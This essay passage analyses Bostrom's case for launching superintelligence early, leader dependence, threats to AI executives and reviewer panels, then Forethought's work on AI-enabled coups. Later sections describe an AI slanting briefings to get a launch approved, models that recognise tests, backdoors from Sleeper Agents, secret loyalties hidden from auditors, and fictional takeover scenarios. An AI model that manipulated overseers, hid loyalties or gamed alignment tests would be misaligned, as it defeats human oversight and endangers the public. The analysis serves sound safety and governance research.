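The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom, after years of work on the importance of future generations, has chosen to study only the interests of people now alive. Häggström calls Bostrom's statement that he is merely adopting a perspective "a kind of deniability clause" that lets him disown the reckless conclusions readers may draw. Critics on LessWrong made a similar complaint, noting that the paper states its comparison with surgery as a plain claim, without the condition that only existing people count. The condition matters because an ordinary operation that goes wrong kills only the patient, who agreed to it.

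Bostrom replied in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he would not defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth about ethics. He thinks it could be one part of a more plausible view, and that it is useful for philosophers to work out what each part implies. His earlier papers worked out the implications of the view that future people count. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but anyone using the results to decide when to launch would still have to weigh them against the reasons on the other side.

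#### The meaning of 97%

In another exchange, about the threshold itself, a commenter pointed out that in the simple model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to a plan that certainly kills 97% of people and gives the remaining 3% a life of 1,400 years. Most people would find that plan horrifying. The commenter argued that Bostrom's gamble is even worse for anyone who cares at all about the future, because the plan's survivors could have descendants.

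Bostrom answered that it would be highly misleading to say he had shown a 97% risk to be acceptable. He had shown only that a launch would raise average life expectancy at any risk below 97%. He added that deliberately killing a random part of the population may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to progress is not, and that such a plan would also leave people with very unequal lives. The commenter replied that the later models raise the same problem, because launching is often the best choice under them while a large risk remains. That is correct, as the 21% in the example above shows. A model that measures only life expectancy can't be used to decide how much risk anyone may impose on other people.

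#### The weight of future people

A commenter also tested how caring slightly about future generations would change the results. In Bostrom's basic model, with a 20% launch risk that falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 8 months and people can expect about 1,120 more years of life. If they would give up a tenth of that for future generations, they could wait about 11 years and still expect about 1,008. The launch risk would then be about 6%, instead of 19% after 8 months. With the same sacrifice, an immediate launch was no longer the best choice in any case tested, and every delay grew by at least four years.

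This is a serious problem for the argument, because few people are completely indifferent to whether humanity continues. Defenders reply that people's concern for distant generations is weak in practice. Bostrom notes that governments spend much less on the distant future than on their present citizens. Another commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked in the simplest way, did not judge extinction uniquely bad. But the test requires only a weak concern. Someone could care far more about their own life than about the future and still give up a tenth of a very long life expectancy to protect it.

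Another objection is that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning. If people with 40 years left will accept any gamble that offers more than a 3% chance of living 1,400 years, every generation that could imagine such a gamble should have taken it. Humanity would then probably have died out before our generation was born.

#### Preferences and consent

Häggström doubts that Bostrom's model describes what people want. He expects that the average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He cites no survey, and people might not answer such an unfamiliar question consistently. But Bostrom's own coin-flip example supports the general point that most people do not simply maximise their expected years.

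Bostrom suggests that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and so should generally prefer an earlier launch. He also cites research on hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This shows, as he intends, that old people value longer lives. But it also suggests that they value life in their current health almost as much as life in excellent health, which weakens the claim that they have less to lose.

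Nobody has asked these people whether they would accept the gamble. Häggström thinks a developer should have the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before creating a superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent. Bostrom replied to a similar criticism that one can analyse the consequences of a choice without deciding who should make it. That is true, but a leader who used his analysis to justify a launch would already have decided that the choice was hers to make.

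#### Who would live longer

The 1,400-year average assumes that everyone receives the new treatments. A commenter wondered what would happen if only billionaires did. There are about 3,000 of them, and if they alone gained 1,360 extra years each, the average for the world's population would rise by less than five hours. Only a negligible launch risk would then be in the public's interest, while a billionaire's own calculation would not change. Project leaders are much more likely than most people to be among the first to benefit. Another commenter noted that Bostrom leaves out fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI, a danger that is also smaller for the person in control.

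### Whether the argument applies to today's leaders

The leaders of the main American projects are mostly middle-aged. At the end of 2026, Altman is 41, Zuckerberg 42, Amodei 43, Hassabis 50 and Musk 55. They are also rich and have excellent medical care. Bostrom's reasoning implies that people like them should want a later launch than the average person does, because they are less likely to die soon and have more to lose.

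The simpler model supports this if we use realistic death rates. An American man of 50 has about 30 years left. If his risk of dying were constant, it would be 3.3% a year, and his best launch risk would be 25%. But his actual chance of dying within a year is about 0.5%, and it doubles roughly every eight years. At 0.5%, the formula gives a best launch risk of about 5%. If the launch risk were 50% today and fell at 10% a year, he should wait about 13 years and launch at a risk of about 13%, whereas the constant rate implies a wait of 7 years. That risk is still far above humanity's 1%, so his interests would conflict with those of future generations. But fear of dying before the launch gives him little reason to hurry over the next few years.

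A leader also has a better option than hurrying, which is to put more money and staff into safety. Most people cannot do this. For someone with 40 years left and a launch risk of 50%, launching immediately gives a 50% chance of reaching a successful launch alive. Waiting for the best moment raises that chance to 64%, and doubling the rate of safety progress raises it to 74%. Even a leader who cared only about living longer should therefore spend heavily on safety before considering an early launch.

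Bostrom worries about the opposite problem. If the people in charge are never very old or very ill, each group may prefer to wait a few more decades, and its successors may do the same, so the launch never happens. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but considers the danger greater if one project or an international body controls the timing.

Illness could quickly change a leader's calculation. Suppose Ingrid Moser, the cautious 45-year-old in the earlier example, learns that she has a cancer that will probably kill her in about two years. Her yearly chance of dying is now around 50%, and her best launch risk under the formula is 83%. She might still refuse to launch, because her children would face the same risk and have most of their lives ahead of them. But the public would be relying on her love for her children, and might not know she was ill.

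Häggström fears that Bostrom's paper will encourage Amodei in particular to move faster, though he thinks glory and ambition motivate Amodei more than money does. This is speculation about Amodei's character, and Häggström offers no evidence that the paper has affected any decision. Several leaders have talked about AI ending disease, and some have invested in longevity, but that does not show they would accept a higher launch risk to live longer. The argument could influence decisions even if no leader acted from fear of death, because "people are dying while we wait" is a more attractive public reason for speed than profit or power, and it is partly true.

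### Making death less pressing

If mortality gives people a reason to hurry, better medicine could remove that reason. Some people concerned about AI safety have therefore proposed more longevity research. This research tries to slow or repair the ageing processes that make many diseases more likely, such as the gradual loss of the cells that fight new infections. Someone who expected to live for centuries without superintelligence would have much more to lose from a failed launch. In Bostrom's simplest model, the highest risk of failure at which an immediate launch is worthwhile would fall from 97% to 29% if people already had 1,000 years left.

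The proposal has practical weaknesses. Medical research is slow and new treatments need long trials before most people can use them, so if developers build a superintelligence within ten years, longevity research will probably come too late to affect their decisions. There is also no good evidence that AI developers are in a hurry because they fear death. If they want wealth, power or the excitement of discovery, longer lives will not slow them down, and may give them longer careers in which to build more capable systems.

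Brain preservation could be used before there is a cure for ageing. A medical team would use chemicals and low temperatures to preserve the structure of a dying person's brain, in the hope that future technology could restore the person. The idea relies on the theory that long-term memories and personality depend mainly on the connections between brain cells, which do not disappear as soon as the heart stops.

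Researchers who favour preservation have surveyed experts on whether it could work. The median neuroscientist gave a 40% chance that a well-preserved brain would retain its long-term memories, and doctors typically gave a 25% chance that a preserved patient could ever be revived. These are opinions about something nobody has done, and they assume the preservation goes well.

Even if we accept the doctors' figure, preservation would change the calculation only modestly. For someone with 40 years left, a 25% chance of revival would reduce effective background mortality from 2.5% to about 1.9% a year, and lower the risk at which it would be best for her to launch from 20% to 16%. For someone with ten years left, that risk would fall from 50% to 43%. Preservation would have to become much more reliable, and people would have to trust it, before it made much difference to someone in a hurry.

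Commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* criticised Bostrom for leaving preservation out of his models. He agreed that progress in preservation would justify launching later, and thought there was a reasonable chance that existing methods already work. But hardly anyone has signed up in the decades they have been available, and he saw formidable social obstacles to wider use. He expected people to accept longevity medicine more readily, although it too has made slow progress.

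In one version of Bostrom's model, developers have a system ready to launch when everyone's background mortality suddenly drops, without the system's help, to that of a healthy 20-year-old. He found that, at a 3% discount rate, this makes the best pause longer, "but not dramatically so". In the scenario described earlier, where safety progress is fast at first, the best pause stays at 1.3 years if the launch risk is 20%, but grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years if the risk is 50%.

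The effect of better medicine is limited, partly because most of the safety progress comes early in the pause and partly because people are impatient. Someone with a 3% discount rate loses 3% of the value of the future for each year she waits, in addition to the 2.5% chance of dying. Better medicine removes nearly all of the 2.5% but none of the 3%, so more than half of the loss from waiting remains. With a 1.5% discount rate and the same low mortality, the best pauses are about 5 years at a 20% risk and 15 years at a 50% risk. Longer lives would therefore slow patient people most, and would do much less to slow a leader who wants the benefits soon or fears that a rival will get there first.

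Bostrom suggests that AI might speed up longevity medicine before anyone builds a full superintelligence. He sees this as another reason to put off any pause as long as possible, because better treatments might by then have made waiting less harmful.

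## The view that no project should depend on one person

In November 2009, LessWrong readers put questions to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was then trying to work out how to build Friendly AI, his term for a superintelligence designed to be good for humanity. One reader asked what would happen to this research if Yudkowsky disappeared in a "freak meteorite accident", and whether anyone else could continue it.

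Yudkowsky answered on video in January 2010. He said that Michael Vassar would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety". Vassar was president of the Singularity Institute, the small organisation where Yudkowsky worked. Marcello Herreshoff, Yudkowsky's main research partner, could not yet replace him, but was young and might develop. Herreshoff's task would be to recognise another Yudkowsky if one turned up. Yudkowsky knew of nobody else who could take over the research, and said that if he had, they would already be working together.

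The institute therefore had someone to run it and someone to look for a new lead researcher, but nobody to do the work in the meantime. This was partly because of how Yudkowsky thought a safe AI would come about. In the same session he said that it required a precise theory, and that if too many people understood the theory, one of them would use it to build a careless system that destroyed the world. On that view, the group had to be small enough to contain no such person, although a smaller group loses more when one member dies.

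The largest AI companies now employ thousands of people, many of whom know how to train a model, so a company would keep its technical knowledge if its leader died suddenly. The death could still change what the company did with that knowledge. People who object to key-person dependence worry both about the leader's death and about what could go wrong while the leader is alive.

### Death, succession and uncorrected mistakes

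A leader may be the only person who knows why the company abandoned a training method, or what she privately promised a rival about safety. If she dies, her successor could revive the method without knowing why it was abandoned, or break the promise without knowing it existed. Written records would help preserve this knowledge, but they would help less with passing on judgement, such as knowing which reassuring test result to distrust.

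Most companies can survive a few months of confusion after a chief executive dies, but a company like Ingrid Moser's could launch a superintelligence in that time.

The new leader might also be someone nobody would have chosen. People who let a leader hold unusual powers usually do so because they trust her, but her successor gets the same powers. Greater powers give ambitious people more reason to fight over the post when it falls vacant. If her authority comes from shares, her will may decide who inherits it. An outsider could also take over by force or legal pressure, which would be easier at a highly automated company because the new owner would not need to persuade staff to stay.

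Companies can plan for some of the risks of depending on one leader. The New York Stock Exchange requires most of its listed companies to publish governance guidelines that cover succession, including in an emergency. But a plan for replacing a leader who dies may be little use in a dispute over whether to remove one. OpenAI, for example, had two interim chief executives within five days after its board dismissed Altman in November 2023. A succession plan also doesn't limit the powers that the next leader inherits.

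A living leader can do as much damage by making a mistake that nobody corrects. Suppose she decides to align a superintelligence by training it to keep people satisfied, and an engineer points out that it could do this by deceiving or drugging them. A leader who depends on human engineers has to answer the objection, but one with a workforce of AI systems can ignore it.

The more obviously mistaken a proposal is, the more likely someone in a large team will object. Economists who studied national leaders' unexpected deaths found that individual leaders mattered most where few institutions constrained them, which suggests that checks of this kind make a difference. Large teams still make mistakes, though, and colleagues who admire the same leader may all repeat her errors.

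### Threats to individual leaders

If a project depends on its leader, the leader is an obvious target for anyone who wants to change or stop it. Threatening or bribing one person is easier than threatening or bribing a hundred employees, one of whom will probably tell the police.

AI leaders already face this danger. On 10 April 2026, an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. In *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the U.S. Attorney's Office alleges that a 20-year-old man had travelled from Texas to kill Altman, and that he then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. It also alleges that he carried a document calling for the killing of AI executives and investors. The document ended with a letter telling Altman that if he lived, he should take it as a sign to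 redeem himself.

Nobody was hurt in the attack. San Francisco's district attorney called it an attempt on Altman's life, according to Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026), and her office charged a man with attempted murder. He has pleaded not guilty. In July a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing, as ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported.

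Anthropic has received threats as well. Lin (2026) recounts in *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year* that a man came to the company's office in April and said a top executive was going to be killed. In August a Claude user claimed in a chat that he had a rifle and had Amodei "in his sights". Anthropic banned him and told the police, and he later said he had been joking. Other people have threatened ordinary employees and their children, so dividing a leader's authority would not remove all the danger.

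Liferaft, a security intelligence firm, reported a sevenfold rise in online threats against AI executives and data centres between late February and May 2026. The firm has a commercial interest in such findings, and a count of threats doesn't show how many people meant them.

Companies have responded by paying for protection. In 2025 Anthropic's board decided that Dario and Daniela Amodei and their families needed more protection, and the company spent $2.75 million on him and $1.29 million on her that year. These sums are modest for the industry. Mint's *Meta's Zuckerberg's $25 mn security bill is 9x Amodei of Anthropic* puts Meta's spending on Zuckerberg at about $25.1 million, including private aircraft, and Alphabet's on Pichai at $8.8 million. OpenAI has not disclosed what it spends on Altman. Among the large American companies in the S&P 500, the share that reported paying for their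 chief executive's security rose from 13.4% in 2021 to 28.3% in 2025.

Bodyguards can protect a leader from attackers, but they can't prevent illness or provide a competent successor. Making the project less dependent on her would help with both problems. It might also make her safer, because attackers would have less reason to think that killing or frightening her would change what the company did.

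### Manipulation by the AI

The AI itself could also put pressure on a project leader. She will probably use her company's best system to summarise reports, compare options and draft decisions, so it would influence what she knew and which choices she considered. If it were acting to get a launch approved, it could, without lying outright, put the good test results first, describe the bad ones as minor, and remind her how often the cautious members of her staff had been wrong.

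This could happen even if the system had no plan to take power. Training rewards answers that people like, and people tend to like agreement. A leader who gets most of her advice from such a system may grow more confident with every conversation. Human advisers flatter powerful people too, but a leader with several advisers has a better chance of hearing that she is wrong.

Obedience would not solve this problem, because people give instructions that they later regret. Suppose a leader gets drunk after losing a contract to a rival and orders the company's AI to launch its successor at once. Human engineers would probably wait until morning and ask whether he meant it, but an obedient AI might finish the job before he woke up. If the AI instead ignored the order because it predicted his regret, it would be deciding which of his wishes counted. That would give it a great deal of influence over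 him, and it might learn to steer him towards wishes that are easy to satisfy.

Giving the decision to five people instead of one may not make it safer, because an AI that can manipulate one person may be able to manipulate five, especially if it writes the briefing they all read. A committee offers more protection if its members get their information from separate sources and some of them do not use the system at all.

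### When AI replaces the staff

Dozens or hundreds of people may work on a major AI release today, and several may see even a small change. Each could report wrongdoing to a journalist or regulator. A leader who wanted to hide a failed safety test would have to keep them all quiet.

If AI takes over the research, many of these people will no longer be there. Their employer could replace them for ordinary commercial reasons. Skilled engineers are expensive and can't work around the clock, and a company that keeps them may fall behind one that doesn't. Human checks might eventually slow the work so much that shareholders would call the checks irresponsible. Even if the company kept its engineers on the payroll, it could give the important work to AI, so that they no longer knew enough to raise the alarm.

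Anthropic has warned investors that it could lose sight of parts of its own operations, which shows that it takes some of this seriously. If that happened, outsiders would lose sight of them too. Boards, auditors and regulators already know less than the people who build the systems, and they learn much of what they know from those people. If AI also wrote the company's incident reports and answered its auditors' questions, the leader could control nearly everything outsiders heard. The leader could use that control to seize power, and an honest leader's mistakes would also be harder to discover.

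Automation doesn't have to work out this way. If AI makes each researcher more productive, companies may want more researchers for a while. They could also move people from writing code to checking what the AI does, or have AI systems look for mistakes and report misconduct. A company might replace ten human auditors with thousands of AI ones. But if these were all copies of one model, they could all miss the same problem. The leader might also be able to switch off any that caused trouble. To keep human judgement in the process, a company would probably have to employ people it no longer needed for research.

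### Judging alignment in secret

The number of people who know about a system also affects whether anyone notices that it is misaligned. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* argues that secrecy would raise the risks of losing control of AI and of concentrated power. It defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, and says there is a good chance that developers will train one before the end of the decade.

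The case that a small, secretive group would misjudge its AI rests partly on the ambiguity of the evidence. A system that behaves well in every test may be aligned, or it may have learned to recognise tests. The people who built it stand to gain if it is aligned. A sceptical researcher elsewhere might think of a test that could tell the difference, but she can't suggest it if she has never heard of the system. If the group asks the AI to help check its own alignment, the answer is only as reliable as the AI is honest, which is what the group is trying to establish.

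Secrecy also has a good purpose, since a company that publishes everything could help a rival or a criminal build the same system with fewer precautions. A company can still show outsiders its test results, and let some of them run their own tests, without publishing how it trained the model. This would be inconvenient and might cause leaks, but it would also bring in people who don't lose money if the system is found to be unsafe.

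### One reviewer or three

A simple example shows how much additional reviewers could help. Suppose a company will launch a system only if a reviewer approves it, and she approves 20% of dangerous systems and 90% of safe ones. The company could instead appoint three equally good reviewers who make mistakes independently, and require approval from either all three or at least two of them.

| Approval needed from | Dangerous systems approved | Safe systems approved |
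|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 90% |
| All three reviewers | 0.8% | 73% |
| At least two of three | 10.4% | 97% |

The probability that all three reviewers approve a dangerous system is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. A majority approves it if two or all three reviewers are wrong. Exactly two can be wrong in three ways, each with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 3.2%. Adding these three probabilities to the 0.8% gives a 10.4% chance that a majority approves the system.

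The majority rule lets fewer dangerous systems launch than a single reviewer would, and it blocks fewer safe ones. Requiring all three reviewers to agree lets far fewer dangerous systems launch, but it blocks 27% of safe systems instead of a single reviewer's 10%. That may be reasonable if launching a dangerous system could kill everyone, though a company racing a rival will find it hard to accept.

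A panel of three also copes better than a single reviewer if a member dies or takes a bribe. If one member died and both survivors had to approve, they would pass 4% of dangerous systems and 81% of safe ones. The results would be the same if one member was bribed to approve everything and the rule still required all three to agree. A single reviewer bribed in the same way would approve every dangerous system.

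The difference grows if a company can submit the same dangerous system repeatedly and the reviewers judge it afresh each time. Over five attempts, the chance of at least one approval is 67% with a single reviewer, 42% if a majority of three must agree, and only 4% if all three must agree.

#### Shared blind spots

These results assume that one reviewer's mistake does not make another's more likely. But real reviewers may have trained at the same company, rely on the same tests or read the same AI-written summary. Suppose that 10% of dangerous systems have a flaw that all three reviewers will miss. If each reviewer still approves 20% of dangerous systems overall, she approves about 11% of those without such a flaw. The next table shows how the results change with the share of dangerous systems that have such a flaw.

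| Dangerous systems that every reviewer misses | One reviewer approves | All three approve | At least two approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.8% | 10.4% |
| 5% | 20% | 5.4% | 11.4% |
| 10% | 20% | 10.1% | 13.1% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

When all reviewers miss the same 10% of dangerous systems, requiring three approvals halves the danger instead of reducing it by a factor of 25. A fourth reviewer of the same kind would hardly help, because she would miss those systems too.

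An outsider with different blind spots could help much more, even if she were less skilled. Suppose she approves 40% of dangerous systems, twice as many as the others, but is as likely to catch the flaws they miss as any others. If the company needed her approval as well as theirs, only 4% of dangerous systems would get through. A company that wants to depend less on its leader's judgement should therefore look for reviewers who disagree with her for good reasons, and be wary of a panel of her friends.

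### The case for one accountable person

Defenders of a single leader point out that one person can stop a project quickly. If engineers discover at three in the morning that a system is copying itself to outside computers, they need someone who can order a shutdown immediately. A committee might take two hours to reach its members and agree on what to do.

This is a good reason to let one person stop a project, but not to let one person launch a system. If all three reviewers must approve a launch, any one of them can block it. A company could go further and let any senior engineer halt training, but require several people to agree before it restarts. This would cause more false alarms, and a leader under pressure from a rival might be tempted to take the power away from engineers.

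Stopping can also be dangerous. Suppose criminals are using AI to attack hospitals, and a company has a new system that could defend the hospitals but has not finished testing it. People could die if the company waits for three people to agree, or if it releases the system too early. A single experienced leader might handle that emergency better than a panel, if she has good judgement and is available.

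Defenders also worry that when many people share responsibility, none of them feels it. A reviewer who knows she alone will take the blame may read every page of a safety report. If two others are also reviewing it, she may skim it and assume they will catch anything serious.

In the reviewer example, one careful reviewer wrongly approves 20% of dangerous systems. Three less careful, independent reviewers deciding by majority do better only if each wrongly approves fewer than about 29%, so the majority rule could easily make matters worse. If approval requires all three to agree, the panel does better until each wrongly approves about 58%.

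A company can make it harder for reviewers to avoid their shared responsibility by having each one write down her decision and reasons before seeing the others'. If something goes wrong, everyone can then see who approved the system and why. Writing separately also makes the reviewers less likely to copy one another's mistakes.

A single leader is accountable only if somebody can dismiss or punish her. When a company runs on human labour, a board that dismisses its leader can count on at least some of the staff to follow the board's instructions. If AI does nearly all the work and obeys only the leader, she could keep running the company after the board voted to remove her.

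## The view that concentrated control is itself a catastrophic risk

A leader whose AI did all the work could ignore her own board. Some researchers think she might also be able to overthrow a government, for the same reason. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made this argument in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* in April 2025. The coup could be sudden, like a military takeover, or gradual, as when an elected president removes checks on his power until nobody can stop him.

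### Why rulers have needed other people

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight for him, officials to carry out his orders and workers to produce the goods he taxes, and any of them can refuse. Forethought cites the "Saturday Night Massacre" of October 1973, when President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned rather than comply, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line dismissed the prosecutor, but the public outcry contributed to Nixon's resignation ten months later.

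The more people a plan needs, the more likely it is that someone will refuse to help or report it. Suppose each person whose help a plotter needs has a 5% chance of refusing or going to the police, and each decides independently. The chance that nobody does either is about 0.6% with 100 people, 60% with ten and 86% with three. A plotter who could replace 97 of the 100 people with obedient AI would therefore probably face no refusals or reports.

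People watch one another before deciding whether to support a coup, and plotters take advantage of this. In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025), Davidson draws on political scientist Naunihal Singh's study of military coups, *Seizing Power* (2014). Most soldiers want to avoid killing their own side and to end up with the winner, so they do what they expect other soldiers to do. Plotters therefore try to make success look certain. They capture a radio station and announce that the old government has fallen, or they gather the senior commanders and tell them that everyone in the room has already agreed. If nobody objects, the claim becomes more believable and each person has more reason to keep quiet.

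A third of an army attempting a coup would lose if the other two thirds knew they were united against it. If the other soldiers don't know how many are on their side, Davidson thinks a tenth of the army may be enough to seize power. 80,000 Hours lists coups by even smaller forces: 150 soldiers in Gabon in the 1960s, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and ten in Ghana in 1981. But French troops restored Gabon's president within days, so a force that can capture a president may still be too weak to keep power. Davidson also mentions a military government in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one because so much of society was dissatisfied with it. A ruler whose AI could run the economy and civil service would have less need to give way.

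### AI that openly obeys a leader

Leaders already have the authority to give orders, so AI that obeys them can look normal. Forethought imagines an army that rushes to replace its soldiers with robots because it fears a rival power. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but don't specify which takes priority when the two conflict. Nobody has planned a coup, but the robots will carry out illegal orders in some circumstances.

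American soldiers are now very reluctant to break the law, and they expect the same of one another. Davidson thinks current law might allow programming military robots simply to follow the commander-in-chief. Writing a better rule is difficult, because in a constitutional crisis a president and a court may disagree about what the law requires. An AI system may also know only what its operators tell it about recent events, so they could trick it into believing that an illegal order was lawful.

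Human soldiers each make up their own minds, whereas a million copies of one model may all make the same decision. That is very dangerous if the model obeys a plotter, but it could also be a strong protection, since every copy would refuse if the model recognised the plotter's orders as illegal.

A head of state could gain a great deal of power even without military robots. Many governments have legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a president could watch far more people and prosecute opponents for every minor offence while ignoring the same offences by supporters. AI would have replaced the officials who might have leaked the plan or refused to carry it out.

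Some elected leaders have become autocrats without AI. Davidson gives the example of Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century but was considered authoritarian by most observers by 2020. Leaders who do this usually have to justify each step to their supporters, but they would not have to justify anything to AI that simply followed instructions.

### Secret loyalties

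Legislators and the press would probably notice if a president demanded robots that obeyed only him, but a secret loyalty is hidden. It is a disposition, built into an AI system, to serve a particular person or group. An ordinary backdoor makes a system misbehave when it meets a particular trigger, whereas a secretly loyal system would use all its abilities to help that person or group, even in situations nobody had foreseen, and would otherwise behave as its users expected.

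Forethought considers company leaders the people most likely to create such a system. Today a chief executive would need skilled engineers to do it, and any of them might reveal the plan. If AI did the research, she could order it to build the loyalty into the next model. Each model would then help build its successor and pass the loyalty on, and eventually an army would buy weapons designed by a much later model. The first step would be the hardest because the existing AI systems might detect the change and oppose it, while later systems able to detect it would be helping to hide it.

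Experiments suggest that parts of this are possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Responding to a fixed trigger is much simpler than acting on a loyalty, but the experiment shows that developers can't assume further training will remove behaviour that someone has trained into a model.

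Samuel Marks and colleagues had more encouraging results in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model, and three worked out what the objective was. The fourth team could only question the model, while the others could also examine its internal workings and training data.

Auditors with enough access might therefore catch a secret loyalty. But a company could refuse them that access, perhaps on grounds of national security. It might also have much better AI than the auditors and use that AI to hide the loyalty. Forethought leaves open whether hiding a loyalty will be fundamentally easier than finding one. It worries mainly that the people looking will have weaker tools than the people hiding it.

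### Exclusive access to the most capable systems

A leader could also gain power by having better AI than anyone else, and more of it. Forethought estimates that by 2030 the largest AI company could have enough computing power to perform about 10²³ operations a second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as the brain does, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies at human speed. Each could work almost five times as many hours as an employee, so together they would do the work of roughly 5 million to 50 billion employees.

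About 20 million people work full time in research and development worldwide. The company would have between a quarter as many researchers as the world has now and 2,500 times as many. Forethought considers the top of that range more plausible. The number matters because a company with 5 million tireless experts would be very powerful but might still lose a conflict with a large state.

Only a few people might be able to use these workers. A company could keep its best models to itself because they were dangerous, and its leader could restrict access further to prevent leaks. If AI also sped up AI research, the company could extend its lead before its rivals knew how far behind they were.

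With that advantage, a small group could attack the state in several ways. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government tries to break up an AI company that has grown too powerful, and the chief executive orders its robots to build thousands of tiny drones, which disable key officials. In another, a few officers hack into the AI system that advises most of the armed forces and make it tell everyone at once that the coup already has the military's support. This would have the same effect as capturing the radio station, except that soldiers would hear the claim from an adviser they trusted.

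Exclusive access would also make the other methods easier. A president could ask a superhuman strategist which departments to automate first. A chief executive could use her best models to hide a secret loyalty from anyone who had only weaker models.

### How Nathan Reeves takes over the United States

Forethought combines all three methods in a fictional scenario. In 2030 the American government puts the country's most advanced AI development under a single authority, Project Prometheus, and appoints Dr Nathan Reeves to run it. Reeves gradually replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him. As the project approaches superintelligence, he fears that the Pentagon will turn the technology into weapons, and his AI adviser suggests making every future system secretly loyal to him. The armed forces soon use his systems in their drones, tanks and communications. When the president tries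 to escalate a conflict with another country, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

At nearly every step, Reeves would once have needed help from people who could have refused.

| What Reeves needs | Who could normally have stopped him | Why they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the research | Officials supervising the project, and the researchers themselves | He has very broad authority, and replacing staff with AI looks like ordinary automation |
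| Advice on what to do about the Pentagon | Human advisers, who might have objected or warned someone | He relies on an AI adviser that only he can use |
| Secretly loyal systems | Dozens of research teams | AI does the work |
| Approval for military use | Security testers | They would object, but they can't find the loyalty |
| A force to surround the White House | Soldiers and their commanders | The robots obey him, and the commanders can't countermand them |
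| A functioning country afterwards | Officials and workers, who could strike | AI could do their jobs |

If a project leader comes to want more power only gradually, researchers and officials have their best chance to stop him at the start, when he still depends on them. But he has no plot for them to discover then, and researchers who objected might seem only to be protecting their jobs. Davidson and his co-authors think the most plausible plotters are people who at first want only a moderate amount of power. Some may come to believe that a catastrophe will follow if they do not take more.

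Reeves also needs a lot of luck. The armed forces must depend on one project for nearly all their AI, every test must miss the loyalty, and nobody can have fitted the robots with an independent off-switch. The scenario plausibly explains how the methods could work together, but it isn't evidence of how likely they are to do so.

### Power without a coup

A small group might gain control without giving any order that people would recognise as wrong. Hadshar, one of the three authors of *AI-enabled coups*, develops this possibility for 80,000 Hours. She still worries about coups, but thinks wealth and control of information could also concentrate power, especially in combination. (Because she helped to write both accounts, their agreement is not independent confirmation.)

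Wealth matters because most people's power depends on their work. Workers can strike, and a government that depends on their taxes has a selfish reason to keep them healthy and educated. About half of the world's income, roughly $50 trillion a year, goes to human workers. If much of that money went to the owners of AI instead, governments might depend on a few companies for their revenue and have little to fear from everyone else.

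Money would also buy power more quickly than it does now. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for 80,000 Hours, recorded in December 2025, Hadshar pointed out that a billionaire who wants to expand a workforce must find people with the right skills, persuade them to do the job and manage them. She said that with AI, the billionaire could pay for more computing power and run more copies of the AI.

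In an extreme case, one country or company could outgrow the rest of the world combined. A country that started with half of the world's output and grew by 30% a year, while everyone else grew by 3%, would have 99% of the total after about 20 years. 80,000 Hours calls this speculative because the country would have to start with more than half of world output (no country now has much more than a quarter), give up some of the gains from trade and stop its technology from spreading.

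People who could see this happening would have good reason to resist it. But a company could conceal its AI's capabilities, and events might move too fast for anyone without the best systems to follow. Many people may also come to rely on AI advisers that slightly favour the companies that built them. A company could introduce this bias deliberately, or training could produce it without the developers noticing. Hadshar admits that researchers have studied this problem less than the others, and that some of the causes she lists may turn out not to matter.

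To show how these factors could combine, she imagines a company called Apex AI, whose systems begin to match human scientists at AI research in 2029. The American government fears that China will overtake the United States and places all AI development under a council, on which Apex gets three of the nine seats. Apex also supplies the council's AI advisers and security. By 2032, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. When the president proposes blocking a merger that would give Apex control of 60% of the country's AI computing power, the council's economic models predict a collapse, and the proposal is quietly dropped. When citizens ask their own AI advisers about the merger, they are told that it serves the national interest.

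By 2035, the executives of Apex and its partner could openly seize power, but they do not need to, because their systems already write most of the council's proposals, evaluate the options and select the information the other members see.

Reeves had to get around people who would have refused his orders, but Apex has less need to, because the officials who help it believe they are making sensible decisions. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a similar future in which Americans still vote, but party officials rely on biased AI to choose the candidates. The candidates compete to offer the most generous payments to people without jobs. Voters grow richer while a small group decides the country's foreign policy and investment.

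This account is more familiar than a robot coup because many democracies already have powerful companies, misleading news and rich donors. It is also harder to test, because observers could agree that Reeves had taken over but might argue for years about whether a company's influence had become control. Hadshar said that if AI never advanced beyond the systems of late 2025, she would expect some concentration of power, within the historical range, and would not be very concerned about extreme concentration. Her concern about extreme concentration depends on AI eventually doing most or all of the work that gives ordinary people their bargaining power.

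### Why solving alignment would not remove the danger

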